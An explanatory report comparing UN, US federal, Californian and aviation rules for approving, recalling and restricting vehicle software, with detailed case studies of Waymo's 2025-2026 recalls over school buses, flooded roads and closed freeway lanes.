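### When a software update needs new approval

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval or require a new one. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records its assessment and can release the update without asking the authority.

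The car must also be able to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an installation fails. This protects against an interrupted download, but not against an update that installs correctly and then detects fewer pedestrians than the old version.

Whether a retrained detector should need new approval is a difficult question. The approval of a driverless car depends on a safety case, which depends on how well the detector works, so the manufacturer could hardly claim that retraining is irrelevant to the approval. But if every retraining needed new approval, cars with a known hazard might have to wait for the authority before they got the fix.

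In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed in another paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs that authorities examine how a company manages its training data, testing and model changes, without having to approve each updated model. This would speed up both good and bad fixes. A sound process makes a harmful update less likely, but calculations by Zhao and colleagues show that resolving even a small doubt about whether an update did harm can require many millions of miles of further driving.

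UN experts adopted amendments to Regulation No. 156 in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Their list of future work on automated driving, drawn up that spring, still included "system updates and thresholds".

### Recalls and crash reports in the United States

Carmakers don't need federal approval before selling a car in the US. They certify that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can check afterwards. It can take any new car from a dealer's lot, test it and fine the manufacturer if the car fails. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, cites this power in defense of the system. These tests would reveal little about how well a robotaxi drives, because robotaxis don't usually pass through a dealer's lot and the standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags.

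The main legal tool is the duty to remedy defects. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the vehicles free of charge. This is called a *recall* even if the remedy is a software update and the vehicles don't have to be brought in. Cruise issued a software recall to correct how its vehicles pulled over after a side impact. An operator that owns its whole fleet may be able to install an update in a few days, so the recall is useful mainly because it requires the company to describe the defect and the remedy publicly.

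The five days start when the company decides that a defect exists. NHTSA can penalise a company that delays this decision, but only after learning that something is wrong, and for that it relies heavily on crash reports. NHTSA says the crash notifications it received were limited and inconsistent before 2021, when it first ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.

The current version of that order took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes what companies must report if the automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds before the crash:

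| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user | 5 days after the company learns of it |
| Less serious crashes with property damage, subject to conditions that include a $1,000 threshold | The 15th of the following month |

NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports a year from companies with automated driving systems, or about eight a day. Running over a dog would not by itself require a five-day report, because a "vulnerable road user" must be a person.

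The larger gap is that the order doesn't cover events without a crash. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact, though a company must also count impacts that its vehicle only contributed to. The order would therefore not have required Waymo to report most of the nearly 1,600 long stoppages during the San Francisco power cut. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed NHTSA's decision to keep the order but criticised the agency for dropping some earlier requirements and doing little about companies that report too few crashes.

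NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect reports under the order. The approval granted in March 2023 was for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) requested a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. The agency took comments until 25 June.

NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses to start one, but it has to investigate first and the company can fight the order in court. It doesn't approve the remedy before the company releases it. If it doubts afterwards that the remedy works, it can open an inquiry called a *recall query*. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls on its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and NHTSA opened a recall query the following April, after cars with the update had crashed. It has since examined Waymo's recall over school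 buses in the same way.

Robotaxis usually keep operating during a federal inquiry. Federal law thus largely lets the company decide when to return cars to service, and a state that issues permits may have more control over a fleet than the national regulator does.

### Targeted restrictions in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars on the state's roads. Because it grants this permission, the DMV can withdraw it without proving a defect under federal law. A company also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers.

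In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated. The reduction depended on Cruise's cooperation, and Cruise agreed. On 24 October, three weeks after another of its cars dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, a compulsory measure that stopped the whole driverless service.

The DMV's April 2026 rules give it an intermediate option of imposing targeted restrictions, such as limits on a fleet's size or service area. The November 2026 order on Waymo's freeway driving was similarly limited to one type of road. A regulator may be more willing to act early if it doesn't have to shut down an entire service. But a narrow restriction, like one an operator places on itself, protects people only if whoever sets it has understood the hazard correctly.

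Since July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have also been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer. These notices can create an official record of violations that don't involve a crash, such as driving past an officer's hand signal, which the federal crash order doesn't capture.

The DMV also decides when a suspended company may return. It can ask for evidence that the company has corrected the problem, but it has to judge that evidence itself, and the company supplies most of it.

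### Airworthiness directives

Aviation authorities have regulated this whole sequence for decades. In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer must report certain failures and defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. In *Occurrence reporting*, Australia's military aviation authority (DASA) says it accepts reports by phone or email and tells companies not to wait for its answer before correcting a potentially unsafe condition.

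If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*. This legally binding order identifies the affected aircraft, the inspection or repair they need, and the deadline, which may be a date or a number of flight hours. After the deadline, nobody may fly an affected aircraft until the work is done. A car owner, by contrast, can usually keep driving without getting a recall repair.

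The Boeing 737 MAX shows the strength and limits of this system. After a Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down. The software was not changed and still relied on a single sensor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

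China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA let it return 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, with a directive that required changes, including revised software and procedures, before each aircraft could carry passengers again. European regulators made their own assessment and allowed the aircraft to return in January 2021.

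The first directive reached every US airline within days, but it relied on pilots as the interim measure, and a legal deadline could not correct that mistake. The grounding took the decision to resume flights away from Boeing and let each authority judge the fix for itself.

### The four regimes side by side

| | UN rules | US federal law | California | US aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | Critical and significant occurrences, in short-term and periodic reports | Safety defects within 5 working days, serious crashes within 5 days | Collisions, with police notices as a further source | Certain failures and defects within 24 hours |
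| Who can restrict operation | National authorities | NHTSA, by ordering a recall | The DMV | The FAA |
| Who checks the fix | The manufacturer, and the authority if the update affects the approval | The manufacturer, with a possible NHTSA inquiry afterwards | The DMV, if it has restricted or suspended the fleet | The FAA |
| Who permits the return | The manufacturer, unless an authority has intervened | Usually the company | The DMV, if it has restricted or suspended the fleet | The FAA, after a grounding |

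Aircraft and robotaxi rules differ largely in what happens when nobody is sure that a fix works. A grounded aircraft stays on the ground, while a recalled robotaxi can keep carrying passengers unless the company or a state stops it.

### Audits or fixed tests

Governments also disagree about how much to trust the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the UN working group said that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. The alternative is a fixed set of tests that every car must pass before an authority allows it on the road.

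Fixed tests have trouble with new hazards because they cover only what their designers thought of. The parking car could stop for every pedestrian dummy on a test track and still drive into a dog. It's also hard to write one set of tests for both a slow car in a garage and a lorry on a motorway. The AAMVA (2026), an association of North American vehicle administrators, supports the UN draft's focus on what a system must achieve rather than on detailed prescriptions. Under this approach, a company that learns something in service can act without waiting for an authority to rewrite a test.

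All this depends on the company noticing a problem and reporting it honestly. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the October 2023 collision left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An audit of Cruise's written procedures might have found them adequate. An outsider's test doesn't depend on the company's account, and it lets the public compare different companies' cars.

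Even an honest company may be unable to explain what happened. Japan raised this concern about end-to-end driving software in the UN group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In papers from the same month, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 for which the regulation specifies no assessment. Both problems leave auditors with little basis for judging a system.

Prior approval does not guarantee safety. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 with the software that contributed to two later crashes. Companies can also tune a car to pass a published test.

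In practice the two approaches overlap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires approval before a fully automated vehicle goes on sale, and combines tests with a review of the manufacturer's safety documents and management system. Under the UN rules, assessors can run their own tests. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let them choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, including some at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain.

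Monitoring can reveal a hazard nobody listed, which fixed tests can't, so a regime without monitoring would keep missing the same hazards. Fixed tests become more useful once somebody has reported the hazard. If one company's car fails to detect a dog, an authority can test every company's cars with dogs, and also with cats and foxes so that companies can't prepare for just one dummy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts have started work on guidance for turning reports from service into test scenarios. That would help protect people from the same failure in other companies' cars, provided that the first company reports it.

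## Three Waymo hazards, from first incident to fix

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. Each hazard led to a recall, and the school bus and freeway incidents continued after Waymo had updated the software on all affected cars. Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA include short chronologies, so the order of events is fairly clear. But the cars' logs are not public, so outsiders depend on Waymo's account of what the software detected and why it acted as it did.

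| Date | Hazard | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | School buses | A car slows for a bus, then drives on while the bus's stop arm is out |
| 17 October | School buses | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | School buses | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | School buses | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | School buses | Two more incidents occur in Austin, Texas |
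| 11 and 19 April | Work zones | Cars enter closed freeway sections in Phoenix six times |
| 20 April | Work zones | Waymo begins a review that leads to a first freeway restriction |
| 20 April | Floods | A car drives into floodwater, and Waymo restricts service the same day |
| 6 May | Floods | Waymo files a recall of 3,791 vehicles |
| 18 May | Work zones | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
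| 19 May | Work zones | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 17 June | Work zones | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Work zones | Cars with an update begin returning to freeways |
| 1 October–9 November | Work zones | Cars enter closed lanes 11 more times |
| 6 November | School buses | NHTSA opens an inquiry into the 2025 fix |
| 11 November | Work zones | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
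| 19 November | Work zones | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down before driving in.

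Waymo describes this as a general defect in which its cars, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" for a lane that may be too flooded to cross. It does not explain why. A plausible but inferred reason is that most water on roads is shallow, and a car that stops in a fast lane for every puddle risks a rear-end collision. Water also hides the road beneath it, so a deep flood can look much like a shallow one.

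The car probably had enough room to stop. At 40 mph, a car needs about 32 metres to stop on a dry road and 49 metres on a wet one, assuming the half-second delay and braking rates from the earlier examples. Waymo has not disclosed how far away the car was when it detected the water.

Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This was a sensible interim measure because it did not depend on the response that had just failed. But it requires someone to predict where water will collect, and weather forecasts can't predict flooding from a burst water main.

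The restriction may also have been too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either the April restriction had failed to keep the cars off flooded fast roads, or these were slower streets and the hazard was wider than the recall described.

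Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days after the San Antonio event, but the permanent fix took longer. The May recall report lists only the interim restrictions. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

### Freeway work zones: the spring entries

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. These were detection failures because the cars did not recognise the closures.

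Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures. Because these closures were planned, Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps beforehand, which would have protected a car that failed to recognise the sign.

On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area, this time by driving between the cones. Waymo does not say whether it had lifted the April restriction by then or had never applied it there. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the root causes.

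Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News about what seems to have been such an entry. He said that on a ride in May, his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. CBS News does not say whether this was one of the seven cars in the recall report.

Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These causes need different fixes, because better recognition would not help a car that recognises the zone but still treats it as the safer choice. Software that mainly aims to keep away from traffic might make that choice, because a closed lane is often empty. Waymo has not said which other hazards the cars were avoiding.

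The June update addressed both causes:

- It improved the recognition of freeway construction zones.
- It gave construction zones more priority relative to other hazards.
- It made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone.
- It improved the response to emergency vehicles in such zones.

Waymo also improved its procedures for identifying planned closures and expanded the help that remote workers can give a car inside a zone. Slowing down is a useful backup because it can reduce the danger even after a car has entered a zone it should have avoided. Remote help is less dependable because many cars may need it at once, as they did in the December 2025 power cut.

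### Returning to the freeway

The update began on 16 June, and cars started returning to freeways nine days later. The last cars received the update on 29 June. Presumably only updated cars returned before then, but Waymo does not say so in the filing. (According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the return began in July, but the recall report is the better source for this date.)

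Waymo submitted the first version of the NHTSA report on 17 June, after the update had begun, and described the remedy only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July gives more detail about the changes. Neither version describes the tests that justified the return or gives an acceptable failure rate for avoiding closures. By the 3/T rule, showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 encounters with closures without a failure. Waymo may have run far more than that in simulation, but nobody outside the company can check.

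The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's DMV focused on two events. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. According to Rivers, it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

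The DMV's order of 11 November bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. The DMV also noted that the November events followed an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo can return only after it gives the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

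Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too. It is unclear when this began, but the three incidents on 9 November indicate that its cars were still using freeways four days after the Burlingame entries. In the spring, the Field Safety Committee had met within a day of each large cluster. No public source explains why it took longer in November. Waymo may have considered the remaining risk acceptable, or it may not yet have connected the new entries with the earlier ones.

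Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The cars remained restricted in the meantime. The other recall covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

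The autumn entries suggest a failure to show that the June fix worked, or a mistake in judging the evidence good enough for the return. They could also have a cause that the June update did not address, which would mean the diagnosis was incomplete. Deciding between these explanations would require the logs, or at least a description of how the autumn entries differed from those in May.

### School buses: a hazard that an update introduced

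US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for buses, but some then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was an interaction between an old feature and a new one.

An older feature of Waymo's software keeps a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With these predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while children were still getting on or off the bus.

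Testing either feature on its own might not have revealed this. Engineers would have had to run the complete software in a scene with a stopped school bus and continue the test after the car had stopped, because the software would have passed a test that ended at that point. The case illustrates why a change impact analysis has to include every component that uses a changed prediction.

Waymo's field monitoring identified the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo recognised it as the first of a series only later, while its engineers were investigating a rise in the rate of such events in October. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that an Atlanta television station had already broadcast a video of a similar incident in September. NHTSA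 opened its investigation because of media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule. After what Waymo calls successful validation, the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

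On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison with human drivers helps judge the overall danger, but it doesn't account for the fact that a single software release had given about 3,000 cars the same fault.

### The restriction that Waymo declined

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students are usually picked up and dropped off. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents the district had documented and asked whether the company had complied or planned to. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes one of these incidents, in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

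Waymo refused the requested suspension because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School buses run mostly at predictable times, so suspending service for a few hours on school days would have avoided much of the danger. But this would have inconvenienced passengers during busy hours, and Waymo had already updated every affected car.

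The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, lists further school bus incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The second involved a bus on a special-needs route.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document, confirms that this date is 17 November 2025. It adds that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

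NHTSA is also asking what caused the later incidents, which may matter more than how many there were. Waymo had found *increased rates* of passing stopped buses, which suggests that its cars sometimes passed them even before the August release. If so, removing the new cause would have returned the rate to its earlier level, not to zero. This is only an inference from Waymo's wording, but it would explain how a correction could work as its engineers intended and still leave cars passing school buses.

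Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That may indicate progress, especially if Waymo made further changes over the winter. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and records it, and the event on 22 September did not lead to one.

### Comparing the delays

The following table counts days from the first event in each recall report:

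| | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restriction | Same day | At least 9 days | None reported |
| Recall decision | 4 days | 58 days | 71 days |
| All affected cars have the new software | No final remedy in the May filing | 79 days | 56 days |
| First failed step | Reaction | Detection | Reaction |
| Later weakness | Possibly the scope of the restriction | Proof of the fix, return to service or diagnosis | Diagnosis or proof of the fix |

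Waymo responded fastest to the flood, perhaps because the danger was obvious after one event, in which the car reported the water and still drove in. The Phoenix entry on 11 April also involved software that other cars shared, but the first review Waymo lists began nine days later, after five more entries. An earlier restriction might have prevented those five.

The recall dates are a poor guide to how quickly Waymo protected people. Waymo decided to recall the school bus software 15 days after completing the update, but the flood recall came before a permanent fix existed. When a company owns its whole fleet, how long people remain exposed to a hazard depends on when it applies the interim restriction and the update.

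The speed of a redesign is a poor guide to its quality. Waymo corrected the school bus software in less than two months and took 13 days to install the freeway update. In both cases, outsiders learned only from later events that problems remained.

### Why repeat incidents do not give a rate

Waymo's recall documents list 13 freeway entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts don't show whether the June update worked, because Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars encountered in each period.

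Suppose, hypothetically, that the cars encountered 2,000 closures in the spring and 10,000 in the autumn. The share they entered would have fallen from 0.65% to 0.11%. If they had encountered only 1,500 in the autumn, the share would have risen to 0.73%. The real number of encounters probably did change between the two seasons. Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, and by autumn it had a larger fleet and had added freeway service in Austin.

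Total trips are a poor substitute for encounters with closed freeway lanes, because most trips may never have come near one. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or roughly 2.9 million in 40 days, so 11 entries would be about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per encounter could be far higher.

Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, probably because several cars met the same closure or the same kind of closure. If so, they are not 12 independent failures.

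Unequal periods distort the school bus comparison even more. The first known event came 56 days before the end of the update, and the federal query came 354 days after it. Suppose there were ten incidents in the first period and the update then cut the rate by 80%. If exposure stayed the same, there would be about 13 more in the second period, so most incidents would come after the update even though it had worked fairly well. If the update had done nothing, there would be about 63. NHTSA's statement about a majority fits both cases, and school holidays and fleet growth complicate the comparison further.

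A single repeat incident can still disprove a company's claim that its cars no longer enter closed lanes. California also did not need a precise rate to justify a restriction, because the entries had continued after corrective action and people on foot were working in the closed lanes. To decide when the cars can return, though, the DMV will need to know how many closures the cars encountered as well as how many they entered.

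### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says the closed-lane incidents listed in its November recall caused no collisions or injuries. It told Engadget that the November recalls were standard steps in refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). According to Rivers, the company also claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

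Some independent evidence suggests that Waymo's overall record is improving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles fell. Both can be true if mileage grew faster than accidents. For example, if accidents triple while mileage quadruples, the rate falls by 25%.

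Closed freeway lanes are a tiny part of all driving, however, so a serious danger there might barely change the total crash rate. Workers in those lanes face that danger without sharing the benefit passengers get from safer rides elsewhere.

Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence that such entries are harmless. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The true risk may be much lower, since the cars can still detect people and brake for them inside a construction zone.
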